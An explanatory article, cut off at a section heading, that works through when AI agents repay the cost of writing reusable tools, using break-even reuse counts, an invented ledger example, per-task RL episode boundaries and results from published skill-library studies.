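# Episode boundaries and break-even reuse counts in AI agents' tool-making decisions

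## Tasks, episodes and the tools that agents write

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or operating other software, and reading the results. When a job is repetitive, the agent can do each piece directly or first write a small program that reduces the work for later pieces. Human programmers make the same choice when they decide whether to write a script. An agent's choice depends partly on how its developers trained it. In most training, developers score the agent on one task at a time, but most of the benefit of a tool written during one task may come in other tasks.

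The ledger example is an invented case that illustrates the choice. A company's agent converts supplier statements into ledger entries. Converting a statement by hand takes 2,000 tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill for). Writing a helper for one supplier's format takes 5,000 tokens, and each statement from that supplier then takes 500. Each task contains three statements.

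### How an agent works through a task

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Engineers make it an agent by running it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding software assembles a prompt from standing instructions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final answer for the user or a request for an action, such as listing the files in a folder. The software carries out each requested action, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again, until the model produces a final answer.

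Engineers call these requests "tool calls", and they call the command line or web search behind them "tools". Those tools come with the agent, but here "tool" means a reusable piece of code or a written procedure that the agent makes.

Every tool result goes into the prompt, so the prompt keeps growing. The model's context window limits the total number of input and output tokens in a single model call, and an agent can fill it by making hundreds of tool calls for one request. Codex handles this by compaction, which replaces the conversation record with a shorter one when it passes a certain length. The agent's working memory is therefore mostly text, and the model loses any details dropped from that text unless they are also saved in a file.

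A token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Models that reason before answering generate tokens the user never sees, and OpenAI bills those as output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the current price of that leading model as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If all the tokens in the ledger example were output, the helper would cost 20 cents to write at that price, and a statement done by hand would cost 8 cents.

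Tokens are a decent common measure of the resources an agent uses because they track money and time, and because they use up the context window. But two agents with equal token counts can have rather different bills, because output costs five times as much as input at Anthropic's prices, and text that the provider has cached from an earlier call costs only $0.20 per million tokens to read again.

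### How training scores an episode

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts. In a widely used version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the training software samples several attempts at the same task, scores each one when it ends, and compares the scores. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *T2SPO*, give the formula, which leaving aside a small stabilizing constant is

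A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Here R_i is the final score of attempt i, and A_i is its "advantage", which sets how strongly training reinforces that attempt. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

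Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that makes a redundant search and then buys the right product. If the result is above average, training reinforces the search along with the purchase. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the same complaint in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, saying that wrong turns get reinforced as long as the attempt ends in the right answer. He compared the process to "sucking supervision through a straw".

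This is an imprecise way to teach an agent about tools. It reinforces a useless helper if the agent wrote it during a successful attempt. If all eight attempts succeed, every advantage is zero, even if the agent wrote an elegant helper in one and did the work by hand in the other seven. Token use affects the score only if the designers include it, or indirectly through limits on an attempt's length. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, describe a training setup that stopped an attempt after 40 rounds of interaction or once its text exceeded 28,048 tokens, so a verbose agent could be cut off before finishing the task.

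An episode is the stretch of activity over which training adds up rewards to judge and reinforce the agent's actions. Consequences that come after the episode boundary don't count towards the reward for earlier actions. In current work on agents, an episode is nearly always one task. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) define it in *AgentJet* as the complete execution of an agentic task, such as solving a math problem. In the setup of *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), an episode ends when the agent signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on turns. Automatic tests then check the final state of the environment, and the reward is 1 or 0.

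Scoring of this kind gives a per-task objective, meaning one under which each task is its own episode. Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRise*, write the standard version as

J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, τ for the record of one attempt at a task drawn from some collection, and E for the average over tasks and attempts. R(τ) depends on that one attempt and nothing else. If something the agent did on Monday's task made Tuesday's easier, Monday's reward is the same as it would have been anyway.

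Lu and colleagues say in their introduction that standard reinforcement learning for agents typically treats each task as an independent episode and discards what the agent learned along the way. Wang and colleagues say much the same. Both groups were presenting methods that train across several tasks, so they had some reason to stress the contrast with standard practice. But the definition in *AgentJet* also fits their description, and its developers were building general training software, so they had no such reason. It is harder to tell what the big labs do. Karpathy called them "fairly closed", and their practice with their strongest models may differ from what researchers publish.

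### Myopia, and two meanings of "episode"

Researchers call an agent or a training process myopic if it gives no weight to what happens past some boundary. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a toy case in which pressing a button earns the agent 1 point in this episode and loses it 10 in the next. An agent that maximizes only the present episode's reward should, on the face of it, press the button. Tool-making reverses the order, with the loss now and the gain later. If the whole gain falls past the boundary, a myopic agent has no reason to make the tool.

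In the essay, "myopic" can describe either the training process or the trained model's reasoning. Training is myopic if nothing that happens after the episode boundary affects how the model's parameters change. Reasoning is myopic (the essay's term is "myopic cognition") if the model gives no weight to anything past the boundary when choosing what to do. Myopic training might produce myopic reasoning, but doesn't guarantee it.

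The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, shows how a model's goal can extend beyond the period its training rewards. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. The model could end up aiming to collect as many coins as possible over all time, because that goal may also do well in a ten-minute window, or may persist despite doing slightly worse. Likewise, an agent trained on single tasks might still write helpers for use next month. Its training gives it no credit for how useful they are then, but that doesn't necessarily remove the habit.

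A section of Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) is mainly about an ambiguity in the word "episode". Carlsmith uses "intuitive episode" for a natural-looking unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, that designers pick and give reward at the end of. The "incentivized episode" is the period over which training actually pushes the model to optimize. Consequences that fall after this period have no causal effect on the updates to the model. The two episodes often coincide, but someone has to check that they do.

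Carlsmith's test case is a sequence of days, and the designers call each day an episode. Every day the agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. If it received a gift from the previous day's agent, it ends up with 11 points by taking and 10 by giving. Without a gift, it ends up with 1 point by taking and 0 by giving. Taking is better by one point either way, and basic policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, train the agent to take. Under these methods, the incentivized episode is one day, the same as the designers' episode.

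Q-learning, an older method, can behave differently because it keeps a running estimate of the reward that has followed each action. If an agent gets into the habit of giving, most of its giving happens on days that began with a gift from the day before. Giving therefore has a high average reward, and the agent keeps doing it. Carlsmith reports a 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which, of five Q-learning agents shown, three learned to take and two learned to give almost 90% of the time. The algorithm gave no weight to later days' rewards in any of the five. The designers had chosen a one-day episode, but training had rewarded the two agents that learned to give over a longer one.

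A reusable tool can help agents in later episodes, but GRPO seems likely to favor agents that pursue reward in the current episode over agents that write tools for later ones. If all eight attempts at a task start with the same inherited tool, the tool raises all eight scores together, and subtracting the mean removes most of that benefit. The agent that wrote the tool gets no credit for it. This is an inference from the formula. Carlsmith calls his own understanding of why policy gradients ignore later episodes "hazy", and recommends both examining the training details closely and running experiments.

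### What a tool looks like, and what outlasts the task

Wang and colleagues print a small, clear example of a tool. Their agent works in AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps that a program can operate through 457 commands, and at one point it has to log in to the music service Spotify. An ordinary agent does this directly. It picks the Spotify entry out of a list of passwords that it has already fetched, and calls the login command with the user's email address typed in. The tool-making agent first defines a function called `spotify_login`, which in simplified form goes:

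```
spotify_login(email):
    accounts = fetch the user's saved passwords
    password = the one stored under "spotify"
    return the result of logging in with email and password
```

It then calls the function with the same address. The login is the same, but now the email address is a blank to fill in, and the password lookup has moved inside, so a later task can log in with a single line. The agent has paid for this with a longer piece of writing. (It has to pay for testing as well. As printed, the line that selects the password would crash in Python, in both versions. Wang and colleagues' agent repairs functions that fail and saves only those that run without error.)

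Wang and colleagues call such functions skills. Saved skills go into a tool library, which keeps them available for later tasks. The library's usefulness depends on which of three things cross the episode boundary: the tool files, the agent's memory and the credit.

The files an agent writes carry over to the next episode if nobody wipes the workspace. Codex edits files on the user's machine, and they remain there after the conversation ends, but a training environment may reset after every episode.

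A helper kept on disk saves no work if the agent doesn't know it exists. Codex resends the conversation so far with each new message, compacting it if it has grown too long, but a new conversation starts without that record, so something else has to tell the agent about old tools. Wang and colleagues' system selects functions from the library and puts them in the prompt before the task begins. Lu and colleagues pass a single document of written skills to the next task, but not the transcripts of earlier tasks.

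An action in one task gets credit for a reward in a later task only if the training algorithm lets that reward change how strongly it reinforces the action. Saving the agent's files or giving it a perfect memory isn't enough. A developer could keep every helper the agent wrote and list them all in every prompt, but still train the agent on a per-task objective that credits writing a helper only for its effect on the current task.

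The ledger agent could easily be in that position. It spends 5,000 tokens writing a helper during a task with three statements. A week later, three more statements arrive from the same supplier, and because the helper is still in the library, each one takes 500 tokens instead of 2,000. If the score counts tokens, this saving counts toward the second episode. The first episode, in which the agent wrote the helper, scores the same as if no more statements had arrived. A tool may therefore be useful in later episodes without adding to the reward for the episode in which the agent made it, and the question is how many worthwhile tools go unwritten as a result.

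## How many uses repay a tool

A tool costs something once, when the agent makes it, and saves something each time the agent uses it. Call the making cost k, the cost of a job by hand m0, and the cost of the same job with the finished tool m. After N uses the agent has saved N × (m0 − m), and the tool has repaid itself once that total reaches k. The break-even reuse count is therefore

N* = k / (m0 − m), rounded up

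In the ledger example, each use of the helper saves 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 tokens. Making the helper takes 5,000 tokens, and 5,000 / 1,500 is 3.33, so the break-even count is four uses. The first task has only three statements, which take 6,000 tokens by hand and 6,500 with the helper, so the helper adds 500 tokens to that task. By the fourth statement, the total is 8,000 tokens by hand and 7,000 with the helper.

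The count covers only uses of the finished tool. An agent that converts one statement by hand to learn the supplier's layout, and then writes the helper, reaches a net saving at the fifth statement. The hand conversion isn't counted as part of making the tool, because the company wanted that statement converted anyway. Published studies use different units (a "reuse" may be one request or a batch of five problems), so their figures need converting before comparison.

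### Adding the other costs

The simple formula holds only if the agent knows about the tool, the tool works, and its output is as good as what the agent would produce without it. If any of these conditions fails, the saving per use changes. The extra figures here are invented, like the rest of the ledger example.

Searching the library and reading how the helper works takes tokens every time. If this takes 300 tokens per statement, the saving falls from 1,500 tokens to 1,200 and the break-even count rises to 5.

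The tool may also need upkeep. Suppose the supplier keeps moving columns, and the agent spends 1,000 tokens on a repair after every ten statements. That adds 100 tokens per use, which reduces the saving to 1,100 tokens but leaves the break-even count at 5.

The helper may also fail. Suppose it fails on one statement in ten, and the agent notices and converts that statement by hand. Converting by hand takes 2,000 tokens, so this adds an average of 200 tokens to each use. The saving per use falls to 900 tokens, and the break-even count is now 6.

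A change in the success rate can raise or lower the break-even count. Suppose the agent gets 95% of statements right by hand and 98% right with the helper, and a wrong entry takes 10,000 tokens to trace and correct. The helper then saves an average of 300 tokens per use on corrections, which brings the total saving back to 1,200 and the count to 5. If errors that nobody caught at the time made the helper three points less accurate than the agent, the saving would be 600 and the count 9.

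Putting these together,

saving per use = (1 − p) × m0 − m − r − u + g × V

where p is the chance of a failure that the agent notices and redoes by hand, r the cost of finding and reading the tool, u the upkeep per use, g the change in the success rate, and V the value of one more success, in the same units as the costs. The break-even count is still k divided by the saving, rounded up.

If the saving is zero or negative, no number of uses repays the tool and the break-even count is infinite. In the ledger example without the success term, this happens when the helper fails on 55% of statements. The count climbs steeply before that point, from 6 at a failure rate of 10% to 17 at 40% and 50 at 50%. The number of tokens used to make the tool matters much less. Doubling it to 10,000 for the helper only raises the original count from 4 to 7, and no finite number can make the count infinite. The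 accuracy of a break-even estimate therefore depends mostly on the accuracy of the estimated saving, especially when the saving is small.

Some upkeep is needed at regular intervals, however often the tool is used. If the agent had to use 1,500 tokens every month to check the helper, and the supplier sent one statement a month, the check would cancel the entire original saving. With three statements a month, the helper would break even in the second month. Whether such a tool breaks even therefore depends on how frequently it is used as well as on the total number of uses.

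### Strong makers and cheap users

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains an early version of this calculation and splits the work between two models. GPT-4, the more expensive of the two at the time, was given three solved examples of a type of problem, such as finding a meeting time that suits everybody, and wrote a general Python function for it. It then wrote tests from three more examples and packaged the function with examples of how to call it. After that, the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo only had to turn each new problem into a function call.

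Let C be the cost of a call to the strong model and c the cost of a call to the cheap one. Cai and colleagues give the cost of n problems as O(nC) if the strong model solves them all, and O(nc + C) if it makes a tool for the cheap model to use. The O means that constant multipliers are left out. At the time, C was more than 15 times c. If making the tool took one call to the strong model and C were exactly 15c, one problem would cost 15c without the tool and 16c with it. Two problems would cost 30c without the tool and 17c with it, so the break-even count would be 2.

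In practice, the break-even count depends on how many calls it takes to make a tool. Writing and testing took at least two calls, with up to three retries at each stage. If the whole process took ten calls to the strong model, the tool would break even at 11 uses. Some attempts also failed. GPT-4 produced a valid tool in only three of five trials on each of two tasks, meeting scheduling and a set of logic puzzles. At that rate, each working tool takes 1.67 attempts on average, and the calls used in failed attempts raise the break-even count. The test set had 240 problems of each type, so the tools would still have passed break-even many times over.

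The comparison was with using GPT-4 for everything. GPT-3.5 Turbo working alone costs O(nc), and making a tool adds C without reducing that leading term, so the tool might never recover its cost. But the tool raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on meeting scheduling from 18.9% to 100%. Whether a tool is worth making therefore depends on what the agent would have done without it and on how much a right answer is worth.

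### Compiling a skill into programs

*How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements. It starts from skills as agent products now define them, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, each for one kind of task. On every request, the model still has to read the instructions, plan the steps and issue each command. The median request in the main study took 14 model calls.

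Their system, SkillCache, turns a skill into a "capsule" in which programs carry out the mechanical steps and short written instructions remain for steps that need judgment. They tested it on 87 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies a human-written skill and an automatic checker with each task. In one task, the agent replays a log of requests through a simulated cache and reports how often the cache held the requested data.

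Ni and colleagues state the condition for saving tokens as N(m0 − m) > k, which is the ledger calculation in the same letters. (Their inequality is strict, so it asks for one more use when the division comes out even.)

They first tried writing the capsule before anyone had run the task, using only the request and the skill. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and left out three tasks where a run timed out. On the other 84, running the capsule took 0.71 times as many tokens as using the skill directly, by geometric mean. But counting the tokens spent writing the capsule, the ratio was 1.24, and the total was higher than for direct use on 58 of the 84 tasks.

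That result covers only one use, and a tool that hasn't broken even after one use may well do so after three. The more serious problem was that on 30 of the 84 tasks, the capsule cost more to run than the skill, even excluding the cost of making it, so no number of uses would make it break even on those tasks.

Many of the failures came from wrong guesses about details that only show up at run time. On 32 tasks, a program visibly failed and the model recovered by working from the skill directly. Those tasks took 0.92 times as many tokens with the capsule as with the direct approach, so recovery used up most of the saving. On ten other tasks, a program returned a wrong answer without raising an error, and nine of those tasks scored zero. In the extended formula, the visible failures raise p and the silent ones lower g.

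The main version of SkillCache waits until the agent has completed the task once. The same model, acting as a compiler in a separate session, then reads the full record of that run. It removes the steps that led nowhere, keeps the code that worked and replaces values specific to the request with blanks. The system then replays the programs in a clean copy of the environment and sends any errors back for repair. If three attempts fail, it falls back to a written procedure.

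When the same request was repeated, the finished capsules used 81% fewer tokens with Sonnet 4.6 and 74% fewer with the larger Claude Opus 4.8, and average scores hardly changed. Writing all 87 capsules, including repairs, cost $67 with Sonnet and $116 with Opus. Using them to repeat all 87 tasks once saved $64 and $79, respectively. Across all tasks, the savings covered the cost after 1.1 reuses with Sonnet and 1.5 with Opus. The median task broke even after 1.3 reuses with Sonnet and 2.2 with Opus.

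A "reuse" here is one run with the finished capsule, the same as a use in the ledger example. In whole uses, the aggregate break-even count is 2 for both models, and the median task breaks even after 2 uses with Sonnet and 3 with Opus. These counts exclude the original run, an additional request that the agent serves without the capsule.

The capsules did even better in tokens than in dollars. Writing the capsule and using it once took 45% fewer tokens in total than the original run with Sonnet, and 16% fewer with Opus, so a single use was enough in aggregate. Caching probably explains the gap between tokens and dollars. About 95% of the tokens in the original runs were cached input, which the provider billed at a tenth of the normal input price. The published totals imply that Sonnet's compilation cost around $1.60 per million tokens, against $0.70 for the original runs. A tool can therefore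 save tokens overall after one use but need a second to recover its cost in dollars.

A deployed system would probably need more uses than this, for three reasons. The experiment handed each task its own capsule, so the agent never had to search a library. The making cost leaves out the human labor behind the original skills. The savings also include tasks that the agent got wrong, where a lower cost is worth little. Sonnet's average score on the original runs was only 0.54 out of 1, and a capsule made from a failed run will often repeat the failure.

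Repeating an identical request is also the easiest kind of reuse. Ni and colleagues therefore tested the capsules on 66 altered requests, built from 24 tasks on which the original run had succeeded. The altered requests had new input data, renamed files or different wording. The capsules still used 82% fewer tokens with Sonnet and 72% fewer with Opus, and scores rose slightly. Three Sonnet capsules gave wrong answers because the compiler had left a value from the old request in the code. The replay test can't catch that mistake because it runs the programs on the old request. Forecasting how often the same kind of request recurs in real use, and how much work it takes to make a tool that covers more kinds, is a separate problem.

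Visible failures did little harm to the average when they were rare. In 481 runs with capsules that contained programs, the system had to hand a failed step back to the model 11 times. But in the worst cases, failures added many model calls. In one task, the agent had to download economic data for Georgia and build a spreadsheet model. When it reused the capsule, the first program couldn't open the file it downloaded and the second extracted nothing from it, so the model did both steps itself. The run took 104 model calls instead of 53 and scored zero, as the original run had.

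Ni and colleagues also used the division of labor from 2023, giving capsules made by Opus to three open-weight models. With the capsules, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on its low-effort setting raised its average score from 0.42 to 0.65 and used about a fifth as many tokens. For a user like that, both the success term and the token saving favor the tool.

### Skills that never repaid their cost

Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026) got a much less favorable result in *EvoClawBench*. Their benchmark tests whether agents can write useful skills for themselves. It has 100 tasks, most of them office, data and software work, and nearly all consist of five related problems, such as extracting data from five documents.

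They compared three methods. In the first, the agent simply does the task. In the second, it writes a skill before attempting the task, and a fresh run uses the skill. In the third, it does the task once, writes a skill from a short record of that run, and does the same task again with the skill. The skills are mainly written instructions, though they can include scripts.

For the break-even calculation, Peng and colleagues used 12 of the tasks, with GPT-5.4 mini running in an agent program called OpenClaw. Doing the tasks directly cost $1.26. Writing the skills first and then doing the tasks cost $3.75, or $4.13 in the version with two attempts. These higher totals are expected after one use because they include the cost of making the skills. But runs with the finished skills used no fewer tokens and cost no less than direct runs, so the break-even count was infinite for both methods.

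Time was the exception. Skills written in advance took 14 reuses to save as much time as was spent on them, and skills written after a first attempt took 9. A reuse in this study is a run through a whole task, and each of the 12 tasks contains five problems. The break-even counts are therefore 14 and 9 if a use means a task, or 70 and 45 if it means a single problem, which is closer to a statement in the ledger example.

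Those time figures depend on a small saving. The published totals imply that writing the skills in advance took about 25 minutes for all 12 tasks together, and that each later pass through the tasks saved less than two minutes compared with the 18 minutes of direct work. With one run per task, a saving that small could easily be noise. If the true saving were half as large, the break-even count would be about 28, and if it were zero, there would be no break-even point.

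A smaller experiment on four tasks gives some idea of how large the noise might be. A skill the agent had written in advance raised its score by 4 points over direct work, while an empty skill raised it by nearly 20. Peng and colleagues suggest that the altered prompt, the fresh context and random variation between runs could all produce gains unrelated to a skill's content.

Across the full benchmark, the effect on scores varied widely. With a different agent program, nanobot, MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 91.0% to 94.5% when it used skills from its own first attempt, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 77.8% to 1.0%. The DeepSeek agent had produced no skills in that condition. Two other collapses, both in OpenClaw, also occurred without any skills, so the cause was presumably a failure elsewhere in the procedure rather than bad skills.

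### Why the two results differ

One study finds that a tool repays its dollar cost after about two uses, and the other finds that no number of uses is enough. Their set-ups differ in almost every way.

| | Ni and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the break-even calculation | 87, three runs each | 12, one run each |
| Models | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 mini |
| Agent program | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
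| Average task without the new tool | 21 to 24 model calls, $0.90 to $1.21 | 7 model requests, about $0.11 |
| What the maker starts from | a human-written skill and a full record of one run | the task alone, or a short record of one run |
| What it makes | mostly programs | mostly written instructions |
| Whole uses to repay the dollar cost | 2 in aggregate | never |

An obvious explanation is the form of the tool. A program runs outside the model, which sees only the inputs and the result. Written instructions go into the prompt, the model has to read them, and then it still has to carry them out one command at a time. Ni and colleagues have direct evidence that this matters. Capsules made entirely of programs saved 89% of tokens with Sonnet and 87% with Opus, while those that fell back on a written procedure saved 56% and 48%. (The fallback cases were probably harder tasks, so the comparison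 isn't quite fair.)

But it can't be the whole explanation. In a cleaner comparison, Ni and colleagues gave the agent a written procedure for each of the 87 tasks, and it still used 67% fewer tokens with Sonnet and 52% fewer with Opus.

The size of the job seems at least as important. GPT-5.4 mini averaged seven requests per task, so a skill could remove few steps, and reading the skill took up a larger share of the run. The tasks also had repetition built in. An agent with five similar files to process can write one script and run it five times without calling it a skill. If agents did this, the direct runs already included some of the benefit.

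The quality of the starting material differs too. SkillCache started from a working human-written skill and a complete record of the commands. The agents in *EvoClawBench* wrote their skills either before seeing how the task went, which also worked badly for Ni and colleagues, or from a length-capped summary. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites SkillsBench results in which skills written by people raised success rates, while skills that models wrote for themselves gave no average benefit.

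Which model makes the tool may also matter. GPT-5.4 mini wrote its own skills. The DeepSeek results show that a weak model can benefit a lot from a strong model's tools, but it may not be able to make good ones itself. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed every time it tried to make a tool for three of the six problem types, usually because its function worked only on the examples it had seen.

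Both studies measured reuse by running the same task again on the same data. That doesn't explain the gap between their counts, but it does make both counts optimistic for an agent whose work varies. Nobody has yet changed these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much of the gap each explains. A break-even count of two or three uses looks realistic for long jobs with many mechanical steps, when a capable model has a successful run to work from. For short jobs and instructions written from scratch, there may be no saving.

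### What it costs to read and find a tool

Xu and Wu tested whether shortening skills lowers the cost of using them. They ran 40 SkillsBench tasks, with GPT-5.4 mini as the small model and GPT-5.5 as the large one. They used several methods to shorten the human-written skills, by up to 54%, and priced every run at the provider's published rates.

On the small model, none of the shorter skills saved any money. The average skill was 4,550 tokens long, while the agent processed around 47,500 tokens per task. Most of those came from the files it read, the commands it ran and their output. The skill also sat near the start of the conversation, in the part that repeats from call to call. The provider billed 95% of all input at the lower cached rate, so shortening the skill removed some of the cheapest tokens in the run.

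Rewriting a skill also has a cost that later uses must repay. Xu and Wu spent $5.40 on having models rewrite the skills. On the small model, the rewritten versions cost slightly more per task than the originals, so no number of uses would repay the rewriting. On the large model, one rewrite lowered the cost from 4.06 to 3.47 cents per task. At about 12 cents per rewritten skill, it would repay itself after 21 tasks. But the success rate fell from 64.2% to 55.8%, so the cost per successful task hardly changed.

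The same data show how much the success term can matter. Compared with using no skill, the original skill raised the small model's success rate from 26.7% to 42.5% and lowered the cost per successful task from about 2.9 cents to 1.5, while tokens per task barely changed. Counting only tokens would therefore miss the skill's benefit.

Shortening a skill can even make the agent use more tokens on the task. In *What Should a Skill Remember?*, Xing, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted a skill's own tokens separately from those the agent went on to use. One style of rewrite, which focused on the order of steps and checks, cut skills to 58% of their length, but the agent then used 1.14 times as many tokens on the work itself. They argue that a skill's value often lies in a few details, such as the exact form of a command, and that an agent without them has to experiment. When they chose the style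 of rewrite to suit each task, total token use fell by 7.0%. At that rate, a rewrite that used half as many tokens as a normal run would take eight uses to save more tokens than it used.

So the length of a skill is usually a minor part of r, and what the agent does after reading it matters far more. The other part of r is the search for relevant tools. Developers can describe five or ten tools in the prompt, as Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) note in *What Are Tools Anyway?*, but descriptions of hundreds no longer fit, so the system needs a separate step to select the relevant ones.

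For that step, the 2023 system used a cheap model to match each problem to a tool, and the model chose correctly about 95% of the time with only six types of problem to tell apart. In the ledger example, if the agent picked the wrong helper for one statement in twenty and then had to do the work by hand, the average use would take 100 more tokens.

As the library grows, search also takes longer and the agent uses more tokens. In *SkillLens*, Yu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for relevant skills and then has a model decide which parts to keep, break down, rewrite or skip. When they started it with the full library instead of a quarter of it, total retrieval time rose from 18.3 minutes to 58.7, and the main agent's token use rose 23%, from 3.17 million to 3.89 million. They didn't study how retrieval time and token use change as a library keeps growing over a long deployment.

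Each tool an agent adds can therefore make the others take a little more work to use. Suppose the 300 tokens the ledger agent uses to find and read its helper rose in the same proportion as retrieval time in that experiment, to about 960. Leaving out other overheads, the saving would drop from 1,200 tokens per statement to 540. The break-even count would double from 5 to 10, even though the helper and the 5,000 tokens spent making it would be unchanged.

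## What an agent rewarded one task at a time will and will not build

Suppose an agent's reward for a task falls with every token it uses. With n uses left in the task, an agent that maximizes this reward should write a tool only if

n × (m0 − m) ≥ k

so the uses left in the current task must reach the break-even reuse count. Uses in later tasks don't appear in the inequality.

In the ledger example, the break-even count is four and each task has three statements. A task takes 6,000 tokens by hand and 6,500 with a new helper, so the agent works by hand. It faces the same figures next week and makes the same choice. Each choice is correct for its own task, but after ten such tasks for one supplier, the agent has used 60,000 tokens on thirty statements. One shared helper would have brought the total down to 5,000 + 30 × 500 = 20,000.

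The size of this loss depends on how the company divides the work. If the first task had four statements, the agent would write the helper, because the task would take 7,000 tokens with it and 8,000 without it. If the library kept the helper, the agent would also use it in the nine later tasks, where it saves tokens immediately. The ten tasks would then contain thirty-one statements and use 20,500 tokens, so adding one statement would reduce total token use by about two-thirds.

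A per-task objective can therefore produce a useful library, but only of tools that save at least as much effort within a single task as they took to make. It leaves out tools for work that comes up regularly but only a little in each task. Logging in to a service is an extreme case, since an agent may do it once per task and thousands of times a year. Even a login tool that breaks even on its second use would not be worth making under this objective, and a single use often saves less effort than making the tool took, as Ni and colleagues found with capsules written in advance.

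### Tools late in a task, and after it

In a ten-statement task, building the helper at the start and using it throughout takes 10,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 by hand. Suppose the agent begins by hand and reconsiders after each statement. After the sixth, four statements remain, and building the helper still uses fewer tokens, 7,000 compared with 8,000. After the seventh, only three remain, and the agent should finish by hand.

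An agent has to know how much of the episode is left to stop investing at the right moment. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a tiny game. The agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for 1 point, but the jump lands it in a trap where it loses 1 point on every further step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment. An agent that can't tell how much time remains never learns this, and the best it can do is stay put.

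They also trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible in 300 steps. When the robot's controller received the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw the robot forward just before the limit. The robot would then have fallen over, but too late to count. A language agent can often work out how close it is to the end from its instructions and the record of what it has done, but not if the user sends statements one at a time without saying how many will follow.

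Under a per-task objective, a tool written after the last statement is worth nothing, as is a repair, test or page of documentation that only a later task would need. In *SkillRise*, the model rewrites its document of skills after each task, and Lu and colleagues credit the rewriting with a sum of rewards from the tasks that follow. If each task is its own episode, that sum has no terms, so the credit is zero whatever the document contains.

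Agents do write tools after finishing a task, but usually because a developer's program requires them to. Wang and colleagues name three earlier systems that typically define skills only once a whole task is over, among them Voyager, an agent that explored Minecraft. SkillCache also does this only after a run finishes. In such systems the developers have already decided that tools should be built, so the agent's reward need not favor building them.

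### When only success counts

Many training setups leave token use out of the reward, and GRPO then gives no signal when every attempt succeeds. Suppose the agent writes the helper in four of eight attempts at the three-statement task, and one attempt with the helper and one without it fail. Each success gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. Both groups contain three successes and one failure, so the advantages in each group sum to zero and give no net signal for or against writing the helper.

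Under this reward, the helper matters only if it affects success in the current task. Neither the extra 500 tokens nor the tokens the helper would save next week change the reward, so the agent has no reason to write it for later tasks and no reason to avoid writing it. If the model already tended to write such helpers, training would leave that tendency roughly unchanged, apart from random drift.

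Limits on the length of an attempt change this. The baseline that Wang and colleagues trained without a skill library was limited to 40 turns and 28,048 tokens per attempt. The software marked any attempt it stopped for length as completed. The reward was the share of the task's tests that the final state passed, so an attempt cut off halfway could still earn a partial reward.

Suppose the ledger agent trained under the same text limit and its invented token counts measure the text. A three-statement task uses less than a quarter of the limit with or without the helper. By hand, the agent can convert fourteen statements in 28,000 tokens, but a fifteenth would exceed the limit. With the helper, fifteen statements need only 12,500 tokens. The limit therefore gives the agent a reason to write the helper when a task has fifteen or more statements, although the helper saves tokens from four statements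 on.

The limit can also make building a tool the worse choice. If the agent has already used 24,000 tokens on other parts of the job and has two statements left, it can finish by hand at 28,000. Writing the helper would take it to 30,000, and the software would cut it off.

This was probably uncommon in Wang and colleagues' setup. After training, their baseline agent averaged 16.4 steps on the standard test tasks and 21.9 on the harder ones, well short of 40. But slow attempts were under some implicit pressure, because the software could stop them after 25 steps once 90% of all attempts had finished, including at least six of the eight for every task.

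GRPO's formula may itself add a small penalty on tokens, because it divides each attempt's contribution by the attempt's length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) shows that this reinforces each token of a short success more than each token of a long one.

In the ledger example, a token in the 6,000-token attempt would get about 8% more credit than one in the 6,500-token attempt. Each token in a long failed attempt is penalized less, because the penalty is spread over more tokens. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect on GRPO training as minor, since successes and failures roughly balance. Some variants avoid the effect. One is DAPO, whose formula, given in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), divides by the total length of all the attempts and so weights every token equally.

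Training on success alone can make agents use many more tokens for little gain. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Doing More with Less Tokens*, trained three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on 640 coding tasks and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. With ordinary GRPO, the largest model's token use rose from 2.9 million per task to 5.2 million, while its success rate rose from 57.2% to 59.2%. Token use also rose for both smaller models. These totals count the whole prompt again at every turn. Any hidden penalty on length was evidently too weak to stop the increase. The study supports the claim that this reward does little to discourage token use, but it doesn't show that agents use the extra tokens to build tools, because it didn't record whether those tokens went into writing helpers.

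### When tokens have a price

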